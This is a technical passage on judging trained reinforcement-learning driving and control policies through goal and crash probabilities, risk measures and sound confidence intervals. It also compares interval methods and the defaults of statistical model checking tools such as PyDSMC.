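Gros and colleagues trained a network on the Barto-big map and saved copies during training. The return was highest after 90,000 episodes, slightly above its value at 70,000, so a developer going by the learning curve would keep the later copy. The researchers then estimated the goal probability of both copies from each cell of the track, with the car starting at rest. The later copy was better overall, but its goal probability had fallen below 0.25 in an area near the start of the track.

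This was only partly the fault of the return. The training runs started anywhere on the map, so the curve averaged over many start cells and the bad area had little weight. A goal probability averaged over the same cells would also have risen between the two copies. The analyst found the problem by asking about particular starts, and a return computed separately for each cell would probably have exposed it too. (The curve also includes exploratory actions, which is a separate reason not to rely on it.)

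The second study used the Ring map, where two routes lead to the goal. One network trained only from the start line and another trained from random cells. The first network never learned to drive the upper part of the track because it happened to find the goal by the lower route first, and the rewards then reinforced that route. On this map, a training run from the start line took about 17,000 episodes to reach the goal for the first time, so the network was unlikely to explore another route once it had found one.

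The learning curve did not show that the policy had learned only half the map, because every training run began at the start line and the lower route was enough to earn the reward. This gap counts as a failure only if people will use the car from other starting points on the track, in which case the goal probability from the upper cells is the number to check.

### Reading several measures together

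In the PyDSMC paper, Gros and colleagues checked trained policies on eight benchmarks and computed several properties for each. Four of the results are:

| Benchmark | Return, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Return, undiscounted | Average steps | Goal probability | Additional property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.14 | 0.25 | 112 | 0.49 | Collision probability 0.00 |
| MountainCar | 41.4 | 95.1 | 81 | 1.00 | Average acceleration 0.08 |
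| ProcGrid Traffic Gym | 170.5 | 208.8 | 32 | 0.84 | Crash probability 0.08 |
| Half Cheetah | 247.7 | 3,247 | fixed | none | Probability of a negative return 0.009 |

In this version of Minigrid, the agent crosses a grid with three moving obstacles. A collision gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal gives $1 - 0.9 \times \text{steps}/144$. The agent reaches the goal in about half of its runs and almost never collides. The paper concludes that it often stands still until the step limit. Its average return is only 0.14, which on its own looks like near-total failure and could mean that the agent keeps colliding.

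The other figures support most of this. Dividing the undiscounted return by the goal probability gives an average reward of about 0.51 per successful run, which corresponds to 78 steps. If the remaining runs all last 144 steps, the average length should be $0.49 \times 78 + 0.51 \times 144 \approx 112$, which matches the table. So nearly all the unsuccessful runs time out. The averages don't show whether the agent stands still, turns on the spot or wanders about in these runs, but watching a few of them would.

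MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, shows how much discounting can lower the return of a successful policy. The policy reaches the top in every run, but its discounted return is 41 out of a possible 100. Discounting reduces a reward of 100 at step 81 to about 45, and penalties for acceleration account for the rest of the gap. Someone who saw only the return might keep training a policy that already succeeds.

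ProcGrid Traffic Gym extends Racetrack with randomly generated tracks. Its goal and crash probabilities add up to 0.92, so about 8% of runs reach the step limit without either outcome. The paper gives 150 as the highest possible undiscounted return, but the measured average is 209. According to the reward description, subgoals can earn another 100, so the true maximum appears to be 250. Such errors matter because some statistical methods can guarantee their intervals only if the limits on the return are correct. Goal and crash probabilities avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1.

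### Measures of single decisions

Judging a policy by its individual decisions, for example by how often it picks the best action, can be even more misleading than judging it by the return. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a Frozen Lake policy that matches an expert in every state except one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but if most runs pass through that state, most runs fail. Similarly, *Tracking the Race* by Gros and colleagues found that networks trained on a fixed set of expert examples chose the optimal acceleration most often but crashed more than the reinforcement learning networks. The shortest routes pass close to walls, where one small error causes a crash.

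Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, measured the safety of a network's decisions by its *safe rate*, the share of a specified set of inputs for which the network satisfies a safety rule. For a small wheeled robot, one rule was that it must turn right if obstacles are close on the left and in front. They tracked this rate during training, along with the share of recent runs in which the robot reached its target, and averaged the results over five training runs.

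Early in training, the safe rate was high because the robot mostly stayed near its starting point. A policy can thus satisfy a safety rule, or have a low crash probability, by barely moving. Late in training, the success rate stayed high while the safe rate fell. Around episode 25,000, the network had begun taking shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles.

The fall in the safe rate is a useful warning, but it doesn't mean the robot had begun to crash more often. The safe rate gives equal weight to every input in the specified set, including sensor readings the robot may never encounter, and according to the paper, it does not measure the true probability of a violation in normal operation. To find out whether the shorter paths led to more collisions, the analyst would have to estimate the crash probability from complete runs.

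### What a yes-or-no property leaves out

Goal and crash probabilities discard information that may matter. Suppose one policy scrapes a wall at walking pace in 2% of runs, and another hits it at full speed in 1%. The second has the lower crash probability, but most people would choose the first. A return with a penalty that grows with speed could rank the first higher. Under a yes-or-no property, a five-minute delivery also counts the same as a five-hour one.

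Some tasks have no goal state. Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, earns reward for speed over runs of fixed length, so the return is a natural measure of how well it runs. In the Atari game Breakout, the undiscounted return is the score. SMC can estimate an average return as well as a probability, and Chakraborty and colleagues used it this way to compare policies for Frozen Lake and Pac-Man.

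The return is therefore a good measure if its rewards reflect what the user cares about, in the right proportions. The analyst can test this as Knox and colleagues did, by calculating how many crashes one successful trip would offset under the reward function. If that number is too high, the analyst can write a second reward function for the check and have the simulator score the same runs with it. The policy doesn't need retraining, because the second function is used only to evaluate it.

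Another remedy is to define several properties, such as "crashes at more than two cells per step" and "crashes at any speed". Estimating the probability of each distinguishes serious crashes from scrapes without anyone having to decide how many scrapes are as bad as one serious crash.

### Measures in between

*Step-bounded goal probability* is the chance of reaching the goal within a step limit without crashing first. Speed affects it only through whether a run meets the limit. With a limit of 60 steps, A scores 0.95 and B scores 0.90, but with a limit of 40, A drops to 0 while B stays at 0.90. The limit therefore has to come from the task, because an analyst who chooses it after seeing the results can make either policy score higher. Discounted return cannot replace this measure, even with a discount factor close to 1. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019)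 gives a four-state example in which two actions both reach the target with probability 1, but discounted payoff and the probability of arriving within a large number of steps rank them differently.

If no natural deadline exists, the analyst can report the goal probability first and the speed second. Chakraborty and colleagues defined their expert for Frozen Lake as a policy that takes the fewest steps on average among those with the highest probability of reaching the target. The analyst must also say which runs count towards the speed. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes one criterion that counts only runs that reach the target, and another that also counts failed runs up to the point where they can no longer succeed. If only successful runs count, a policy can look fast because it fails whenever the route is long.

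Giving strict priority to minimizing the failure probability can raise a policy's average cost. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) simulated a robot that had to reach a goal past obstacles, with 100,000 runs per policy. Policies with the lowest possible failure probability had an average cost of about 19.3 in successful runs. Allowing a failure probability of up to 5% reduced the cost to 16.1. Someone responsible for the robot can decide whether that reduction justifies the risk only if the report includes both the failure probability and the cost.

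*Quantiles* and *conditional value at risk* keep the return but look at its bad outcomes instead of its average. The $t$-quantile is the smallest value $v$ such that the return is at most $v$ with probability at least $t$. Conditional value at risk is the average over the worst fraction $t$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_t = \frac{1}{t}\Big(P \cdot E[G \mid G < v] + (t-P)\cdot v\Big), \qquad P = P(G < v),$$

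where $v$ is the $t$-quantile. The second term includes just enough of the runs with a return of exactly $v$ to make up the fraction $t$.

A successful run has a return of 55.3 under policy A and 74.7 under policy B, and a crash has a return of −41.3 under both. Half of the worst tenth of A's runs are crashes and half are successes, so A's CVaR is $(0.05 \times (-41.3) + 0.05 \times 55.3)/0.1 \approx 7$. The worst tenth of B's runs are all crashes, so B's CVaR is −41.3. A has the higher CVaR for every $t$ between 0.05 and about 0.35. At $t = 0.05$ and below, the two policies have the same CVaR, because the worst runs of both are all crashes. Above about 0.35, B has the higher CVaR because it is faster, and at $t = 1$ CVaR equals the expected return.

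Quantiles are easier to explain but less stable. The 0.05-quantile of A's return is −41.3 because exactly 5% of its runs crash. If the crash probability were 0.049, the quantile would be 55.3. When the true probability is exactly 0.05, no number of runs can reliably tell these two cases apart, so the confidence interval may stretch from −41.3 to 55.3.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, added both measures to the simulator modes. They write that, to their knowledge, SMC tools had until then estimated only averages, which include probabilities. Their method first estimates the whole distribution of the return. For each value $x$, it computes the fraction of runs with a return of at most $x$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality (DKW) then guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all these fractions lie within

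$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probabilities at the same time. The tool obtains an interval for a quantile or CVaR by computing it for the most pessimistic and the most optimistic distribution within this band.

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\Delta$ is about 0.014. If 10,000 runs of each policy produced exactly the frequencies in the example, the interval for the CVaR of the worst tenth would run from about −7 to 20 for A and from about −43 to −25 for B. The intervals are wide because an uncertainty of 0.014 is large compared with a tail of 0.1. They don't overlap, though, so the check would still rank A above B.

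The method has an advantage when the quantity has no known upper limit. Budde and colleagues tested it on a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, measuring the number of draws. After 1,000 runs, the estimated average was 12.9, but its interval ran from 11.8 to infinity, because extremely rare runs with enormous values could raise the average by any amount. The interval was 10 to 11 for the 0.3-quantile and 7.3 to 9.2 for the CVaR of the lowest 30%. Fewer draws are better in this model, so the quantile and CVaR describe the lucky runs. For a quantity such as driving time, where high values are the bad outcomes, the analyst would look at the upper end of the distribution instead.

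Because one band covers the whole distribution, all the intervals computed from it hold simultaneously with confidence $1-\delta$. An analyst can therefore report the average, several quantiles and the CVaR of the same return without adjusting $\delta$ for the number of measures. Separate intervals for goal probability, crash probability and return need that adjustment to hold simultaneously with the same confidence.

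## Computing the confidence bound and the number of runs

Suppose a driving policy crashed in 20 of 1,000 runs, so its estimated crash probability is 0.02. Several formulas turn this count into a confidence interval, and they differ in how wide the interval is and how often it contains the true probability. All of them assume that the analyst fixed the number of runs $n$ before the first run. Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough can invalidate the stated confidence level.

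### The Okamoto bound

The simplest sound formula comes from an inequality that Okamoto proved in 1959. It limits the chance that the estimate $\hat p$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any $\lambda > 0$, this happens exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum (X_i - p)} \ge e^{\lambda n \varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a positive random quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the product is the product of the means, so

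$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\,\big(E[e^{\lambda (X_1 - p)}]\big)^n \;\le\; e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8} .$$

The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds $E[e^{\lambda(X-p)}]$ by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ for any $X$ between 0 and 1 with mean $p$. The resulting bound for $n$ runs, $e^{-n\lambda\varepsilon + n\lambda^2/8}$, is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

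The same bound holds for estimates that are too low. If each side may use half of the permitted error $\delta$, the requirement is

$$e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} \le \frac{\delta}{2} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ this gives 18,445 runs. Precision is expensive, since halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of runs. Confidence is cheap by comparison: going from 95% to 99% raises the number only to 26,492. (The proceedings version of the paper by Budde and colleagues prints two of the inequalities in this derivation the wrong way round, which matters to anyone copying them into code. The extended version corrects them.)

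If $n$ is fixed instead, solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.043 for 1,000 runs. The interval for 20 crashes then extends from 0 to 0.063.

That is very wide for an estimate of 0.02. The derivation assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1, so the width doesn't depend on the count. But a result that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and only about 0.02 at $p = 0.02$. Estimates of probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore fluctuate much less than estimates of probabilities near 0.5, and the Okamoto bound does not account for this.

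### The Clopper–Pearson interval

Clopper and Pearson's method from 1934 works with the exact distribution of the count. For each candidate value of $p$, it asks whether the observed count would be surprisingly high or low if $p$ were the true value, and it keeps every candidate for which the answer is no. With $k$ crashes in $n$ runs, the upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a count of $k$ or fewer has probability exactly $\delta/2$:

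$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{2} .$$

The lower limit is the value at which a count of $k$ or more has probability $\delta/2$. If $k = 0$ the lower limit is 0, and if $k = n$ the upper limit is 1.

Suppose the true crash probability is $p$. The upper limit falls below $p$ only if the count is among the lowest values, whose total probability under $p$ is below $\delta/2$. The same bound applies to the high counts that put the lower limit above $p$. The interval therefore excludes $p$ with probability at most $\delta$, for every $p$ and every $n$.

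Nobody has to solve these equations by hand. With $B(q, \alpha, \beta)$ for the $q$-quantile of the Beta distribution, which every statistics library provides, the interval is

$$\big[\,B(\delta/2,\; k,\; n-k+1),\;\; B(1-\delta/2,\; k+1,\; n-k)\,\big] .$$

Here are the 95% intervals for three counts, together with the normal interval found in most textbooks:

| Crashes in 1,000 runs | Okamoto | Clopper–Pearson | Normal |
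|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.0429 | 0 to 0.0037 | 0 to 0 |
| 20 | 0 to 0.0629 | 0.0123 to 0.0307 | 0.0113 to 0.0287 |
| 500 | 0.4571 to 0.5429 | 0.4685 to 0.5315 | 0.4690 to 0.5310 |

The Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 crashes extends further above the estimate than below it, because 20 crashes are more likely if the true probability is 0.03 than if it is 0.01.

To plan the number of runs, the analyst needs to know which number of successes gives the widest interval. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the interval is widest when exactly half the runs succeed. The analyst therefore only needs to find the smallest $n$ at which the interval for $k = n/2$ has a half-width of at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues obtain 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Okamoto's bound. An analyst who checks hundreds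 of start cells separately needs 8,744 fewer runs for each one. If the policy succeeds in 98% of the runs, 9,701 runs give a half-width of about 0.003, well below the planned 0.01.

### One-sided limits and mixed start states

A certifier often cares only about an upper limit on the failure probability. All of $\delta$ can then go to the upper side, which makes the limit $B(1-\delta, k+1, n-k)$. With no crashes in 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.0030, compared with 0.0037 for the two-sided interval. The analyst has to choose between one and two sides before seeing the results, because picking the more favourable version afterwards raises the error probability above $\delta$.

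*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents an acceptance test based on this limit for customers who can only query a vendor's policy. A run fails if it misses the task objective or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy cannot pass by ending its runs early. The customer accepts the policy only if the upper limit is at or below a tolerated failure probability $p^*$. For $p^* = 0.05$ and 90% confidence, 45 runs without a failure are enough, since $0.95^{45} \approx 0.099$.

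The binomial formula assumes that every run has the same success probability. This holds if each run draws its start state from the same distribution, as GS and colleagues require. It fails if the analyst works through a fixed list of starts, say ten runs from each of 100 cells, because some cells are harder than others. For this case, *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (2014) gives a positive result for using the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the average probability. The one-sided version doesn't always achieve its stated confidence, so an analyst with a fixed list should use the two-sided interval, even if only the upper limit matters.

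### Why the normal interval is unsound

The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. It is

$$\hat p \pm z \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} ,$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The formula has two weak points. The bell curve is a poor approximation when the expected number of failures (or successes) is small, and the formula uses the estimate $\hat p$ in place of the true $p$ to compute the width. If no run fails, the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

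Suppose an analyst makes 50 runs of the first policy for the icy bend, which has a true goal probability of 0.98, and computes a 90% interval this way. The probability that all 50 runs reach the goal is $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the analyst then reports the interval [1, 1], which excludes the true value. In the rare cases with five or more crashes, the whole interval lies below 0.98. Counting both kinds of error, the coverage is about 63% instead of 90%.

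Budde and colleagues did this calculation for every $p$ at the same settings. For each possible count, they computed the interval and checked whether it contained $p$, then added up the probabilities of the counts for which it did to get the coverage. The Wald interval's coverage fell below 90% for many values of $p$, while the Clopper–Pearson interval's never did. The Okamoto bound's coverage was consistently above 98%, so it requires more runs than the requested confidence needs.

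More runs don't fix the problem if failures are rare enough. With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 runs, 37% of checks have no failures, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true value in only about 63%. *MCPA* (2019), a paper on estimating how often a program behaves in a given way, found that for small probabilities a nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 10% of the time. Coverage falls that low when about 0.1 failures are expected per check, because about nine checks in ten then have no failures.

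A minimum sample size is therefore not a reliable safeguard. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), written about tests of language models, warns against intervals based on the central limit theorem for samples smaller than a few hundred. For a policy that rarely fails, even a few thousand runs can be too few. The accuracy of these intervals depends on the expected number of failures, $np$, which the analyst doesn't know.

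The Wilson, Agresti–Coull, arcsine and logit intervals improve on the normal interval but are still unsound, because they reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of $p$. The Wilson interval with continuity correction is slightly wider, to allow for counts being whole numbers. Meggendorfer and colleagues listed it as sound in 2024. Budde and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later withdrew this because coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Some versions of the simulator modes released between the two papers use this interval by default. Version 3.1.281 switched to Clopper–Pearson.

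### An interval of [0, 0] in practice

A table in the PyDSMC paper by Gros and colleagues gives such an interval for Minigrid, where the collision probability is 0.0 with the interval [0.0; 0.0]. The convergence column lists 1,000. If this is the number of runs, the true upper limit is 0.0037.

But that column gives only the number of runs after which the interval first became narrow enough. PyDSMC evaluated all five Minigrid properties together, and the slowest needed 249,000 runs. The printed intervals appear to be based on all 249,000 runs. For example, run length has a standard deviation of 41.73 and an interval from 112.04 to 112.37, which requires about $(1.96 \times 41.73 / 0.165)^2 \approx 246{,}000$ runs. The Half Cheetah rows are consistent with this. The probability of a negative return converged after 1,000 runs, but its interval has the width expected from 2,000, the largest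 number in that block.

The table also appears to round to two decimals, so a printed standard deviation of 0.0 is consistent with up to six collisions in 249,000 runs. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is about 0.000015 for no collisions and 0.00005 for six. These limits treat the number of runs as fixed in advance, which is only approximately right here. The policy almost never collides, and the evidence for this is about a hundred times stronger than 1,000 runs would provide. The logs that Gros and colleagues published with the paper's software would show the exact count.

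The interval [0, 0] is still a bad way to report this result because it is the same after 1,000 runs as after 249,000, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit would differ by a factor of about 250.

### What the tools do by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in 11 SMC tools, using the tools' papers and, for five tools, a current version or its documentation. Eight tools can compute an interval for a probability from a fixed number of runs. Five of these use a sound method. COSMOS and UPPAAL SMC use Clopper–Pearson, while C-SMC, Plasma Lab and the earlier version of modes use the Okamoto bound. PRISM uses an interval based on Student's t-distribution, which corrects the normal interval for small samples.

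Tools do worse when the user specifies the error bound and the tool chooses the number of runs. Of ten tools that support this, only Plasma Lab and SBIP were sound, and both used the Okamoto bound, which requires more runs than necessary. A result from an established verification tool may therefore have less than the stated confidence, and the analyst has to check which method produced it. The survey dates from late 2024, so defaults may have changed, as they did in the tool modes.

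PyDSMC offers both kinds of method and selects one from the user's settings. The choice depends on whether the number of runs or the error bound is fixed, on whether the user asked for a sound method, and on the type of property. A *binomial* property is 0 or 1 for each run, a *bounded* one has known limits, and an *unbounded* one has none:

| Property | Standard, runs fixed | Standard, error bound fixed | Sound, runs fixed | Sound, error bound fixed |
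|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | Normal | Chow–Robbins | Clopper–Pearson | Clopper–Pearson |
| Bounded | Student's t | Sequential Student's t | DKW | Hoeffding |
| Unbounded | Student's t | Sequential Student's t | None exists | None exists |

Chow–Robbins and sequential Student's t recompute the interval as runs arrive and stop when it is narrow enough. The last column applies to an absolute error bound, such as ±0.01. If the user instead specifies a relative bound, such as ±5% of the estimate, the sound choice is EBStop, which estimates the variance from the data and accounts for checking the data repeatedly.

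By default, PyDSMC uses the standard methods, which are unsound. Gros and colleagues say they include these methods because most people use them and they need few runs, but call the sound methods "arguably the methods of choice" for safety-critical applications. To use the sound methods, the user has to set `sound=True` for each property. The usage example on the package's page sets it for the return but not for the crash probability, where the normal interval is most likely to fail. Anyone who copies the example would need to add the setting there to get a sound interval.

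Another line in the same example is more dangerous. The parameter `kappa` is the permitted probability that the interval misses the true mean, written $\delta$ here, but Gros and colleagues describe it in a comment as the probability that the interval contains the mean. A user who follows the comment and enters 0.95 gets intervals with 5% confidence, which are extremely narrow and nearly always miss the true mean.

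A sound method's guarantee also depends on correct settings. The PyDSMC paper marks the returns for ProcGrid Traffic Gym as soundly estimated, but the paper's upper limit of 150 is too low. If the researchers gave EBStop that limit, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Intervals for expected returns

A return can take many values, so the binomial formula no longer applies. If every return lies between known limits $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality extends the Okamoto bound by a factor for the range:

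$$\varepsilon = (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} , \qquad n \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

On Racetrack, the reward is 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for crashing, so returns lie between −50 and 100. Estimating the expected return to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes 41,500 runs.

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the range of returns, so a loose limit on the return can greatly increase it. If each reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the discounted return is at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For a task that gives a single reward of 100 at the goal, this formula gives a limit of 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$, although no run can return more than 100. Using the formula's limit requires 10,000 times as many runs as using the limit of 100, which follows from the reward function.

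The DKW inequality gives a narrower interval from the same runs. It puts a band of half-width $\Delta$ around the whole distribution of returns. To get a lower limit on the mean, one replaces the highest fraction $\Delta$ of the observed returns with the worst possible value $a$ and then averages all the returns. For the upper limit, one replaces the lowest fraction $\Delta$ with the best possible value $b$. Budde and colleagues proved that the resulting interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and is at best half as wide.

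Take policy A from the earlier example, which reaches the goal in 95% of runs for a return of 55.3 and otherwise crashes for −41.3. Suppose 10,000 runs show exactly these frequencies, so the average is 50.4 and $\Delta = 0.0136$. The 95% intervals, with limits of −50 and 100, are:

| Method | Interval for the expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 48.4 to 52.5 |
| DKW | 49.0 to 52.4 |
| Normal | 50.0 to 50.9 |

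Loose bounds on the possible values make the DKW interval lopsided. In the PyDSMC experiments, Gros and colleagues ran 10,000 games of Breakout, whose score lies between 0 and 864. The average score was 25.8, and the DKW interval ran from 24.8 to 37.5. The lower end is close to the average because few games scored far above the average. The upper end allows for 1.36% of games reaching the perfect score of 864, which adds almost 12 points. The discounted return averaged 1.55, with an interval from 1.52 to 13.28. That interval fits only if the upper bound of 864 was reused, although discounting keeps the return far below 864. A tighter bound would have lowered the upper end of the interval.

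### Returns without limits

If returns have no known limits, no method can guarantee a useful two-sided interval. Suppose a thousand runs give returns between 0 and 10. The process that produced them might also have an outcome with probability $\tau$ and value $v/\tau$, which adds $v$ to the mean however small $\tau$ is. If $\tau$ is one in a billion, a thousand runs will almost certainly not include this outcome, so the data look the same whether $v$ is 0 or a million. Any finite upper limit computed from these returns would therefore be wrong for some process that could have produced them.

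The problem affects the normal interval even when limits exist. Budde and colleagues tested it on a small model in which a very large reward occurs with probability 1/1,000 and the mean is 1. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean in only about 39% of repetitions. This is the expected figure if the rare reward is 1,000 and the reward is otherwise 0, because the chance of seeing the rare reward at least once is $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$, and without it the interval is [0, 0]. A policy with a rare but enormous crash penalty has the same problem with the sign reversed, so the estimate of its expected return will usually be too high.

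The interval from Hoeffding's inequality does contain the true mean of 1 here, but its half-width is about 61. A sound method can't detect the rare reward either; it only makes the interval wide enough to allow for it.

Returns that are bounded on one side still allow a one-sided limit. When rewards are never negative, missing a rare outcome can only make the estimated mean too low, so the DKW lower limit with $a = 0$ remains valid. On 44 test cases, the distance between this limit and the true mean shrank by an average factor of 2.6 for each tenfold increase in runs. If a policy's penalties are unlimited, sampling can only give an upper limit on the expected return, but checking safety requires a lower limit.

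If the analyst knows a bound on a finite Markov chain's number of states, its smallest transition probability and its largest reward, they can calculate a length beyond which runs are so unlikely that their effect on the mean is negligible. Budde and colleagues proved that this is enough for a sound interval. But for a chain with only 5 states, a smallest probability of 0.05 and rewards of at most 1, the calculation has to allow for runs of more than 500 million steps, so the interval would be useless. The practical remedy is to limit each run to $c$ steps. If each state's reward is between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the return is then at most $(c+1)\,r_{\max}$, but the limit changes the property being checked.

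### Approximate or sound?

For probabilities, the conservatism of Clopper–Pearson is a weaker argument for approximate methods than it first appears. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) found its average coverage far above the stated level for small and medium samples, and recommends Bayesian intervals instead. Meggendorfer and colleagues rejected those because they saw no way to justify a prior for a general Markov model. The excess coverage is largest for rare events. With 1,000 runs and a true crash probability below 0.0037, even a count of zero gives an interval that contains the true value. The interval can therefore miss only by being too high, so a nominal 95% interval has at least 97.5% coverage.

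This caution widens the interval only slightly, though, and requires few extra runs. In the earlier table, the interval for 20 crashes has a width of 0.0184 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.0174 with the normal formula. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ at $p = 0.5$, Clopper–Pearson requires 9,701 runs, 1% more than the 9,604 for the normal formula.

Gros and colleagues report a larger difference, with Clopper–Pearson needing about twice as many runs as normal intervals under PyDSMC's default settings. Much of this difference probably comes from how PyDSMC chooses the number of runs, not from the interval itself. PyDSMC computes the number of runs for Clopper–Pearson in advance, assuming $p = 0.5$, while its standard method stops once the observed interval is narrow enough. At $p = 0.85$, the normal formula needs about 4,900 runs for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, roughly half of 9,701. When the number of runs is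 fixed, using the normal interval doesn't reduce it.

For returns, approximate methods have a much better case. Budde and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 1,000 runs on 44 benchmark cases and repeated each check 5,000 times. The normal interval's coverage was 94.6% on average and 90.8% in the worst case. It was significantly below 95% in 10 of the 44 cases. Hoeffding and DKW covered the truth practically every time, but their intervals were far wider. Three of the cases are:

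| Quantity | True mean | Half-width, normal | Half-width, DKW | Half-width, Hoeffding | Normal significantly below 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws to complete a small coupon collection | 5.96 | 0.15 | 4.53 | 8.59 | No |
| Time until connected devices elect a leader | 185.7 | 4.83 | 20.75 | 25.77 | Yes |
| Cost until two wireless stations have sent | 13,469 | 184 | 655,911 | 1,311,277 | Yes |

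The limits in these tests were cautious (the step limit times the largest reward), which exaggerates the difference. Even so, an analyst would learn almost nothing from a sound interval for the wireless model, while the normal interval is roughly right, though its coverage is somewhat too low. But on another model the normal interval had only 39% coverage. An analyst can't tell from the data whether a rare, extreme return is possible, so trusting the normal interval requires a reason from outside the data to believe that such returns don't occur.

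This suggests using Clopper–Pearson for every goal or crash probability, with the number of runs planned for $p = 0.5$ unless a budget fixes it. For an expected return whose limits follow from the reward function, DKW is the choice if the number of runs is fixed, and Hoeffding if the error bound is fixed. If the resulting interval is too wide to be useful, or the return has no known limits, the fallback is a normal or Student's t interval labelled as approximate. It should be reported with a probability that a sound method can estimate from the same runs, such as the chance that the return falls below the lowest value the user would accept.

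## Deciding when to stop and how many checks to allow for

Many tools recompute the confidence interval as results arrive and stop once it is narrow enough, because a policy that has not crashed in 1,000 runs seems to need fewer further runs than one that crashes half the time. This saves runs compared with fixing the number in advance, but it can invalidate the statistical guarantee even when each interval is valid on its own. A similar problem arises when an analyst draws one conclusion from many separate checks.

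### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain the problem with a coin of unknown bias. An analyst computes a 95% interval for the probability of heads after 100 tosses and another after 200. Each interval misses the true value with probability at most 5%, but the chance that at least one of them misses can be higher. If each misses in exactly 5% of cases, it is about 8%. (It stays below 10% because the 200 tosses include the first 100, so the two errors often occur together.)

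If the number of checks is unlimited, the chance that at least one interval misses $p$ can reach 100%. The half-width of a standard interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the difference between $\hat p$ and $p$ keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)\ln\ln n/n}$, which shrinks slightly more slowly, so the difference eventually exceeds the half-width. Someone who wants to "prove" that a fair coin is biased can therefore keep tossing it until the interval excludes 0.5, though this may take extremely long.

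Stopping when the interval is narrow enough does less damage, because the analyst isn't waiting for an error. The procedure goes back to Chow and Robbins, who showed in 1965 that its coverage approaches $1-\delta$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0, though it can be lower for any actual $\varepsilon$. The Okamoto bound avoids this problem because its half-width depends only on $n$, so the analyst could have computed the stopping point beforehand. The problem arises when the width depends on the results, as it does for Clopper–Pearson intervals. These are narrower for estimates near 0 or 1, so a lucky streak can both distort the estimate and end the check.

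Suppose a policy has a goal probability of 0.898, and an analyst computes a 90% Clopper–Pearson interval after every run, stopping at a half-width of 0.05. Two sequences of results lead to an interval that is too high:

- The first 29 runs all succeed. The interval is then 0.902 to 1, and the analyst stops. This has probability $0.898^{29} \approx 0.044$.
- Exactly one of the first 29 runs fails and the next 16 succeed. The interval after 45 runs is 0.899 to 0.999, and the analyst stops. This has probability $29 \times 0.102 \times 0.898^{44} \approx 0.026$.

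Together they have a probability of 7%. With a fixed number of runs, a 90% Clopper–Pearson interval lies above the true value in at most 5% of checks. Budde and colleagues computed the total coverage of this procedure at the same settings and found it below 90% for some values of $p$.

The effect can be much larger for expected returns. On their 44 benchmark cases, Budde and colleagues found that the Chow–Robbins procedure's coverage averaged 93.7% instead of 95%. In the worst case, its coverage was 72.3%, compared with 90.8% for the normal interval with a fixed number of runs.

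Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in the correctness proofs of six earlier methods for MDPs. Those methods recompute their intervals after each batch of samples and use the full $\delta$ every time. But the researchers could not find a case in which the implementations reliably failed, because the Okamoto bound used in those methods is so conservative.

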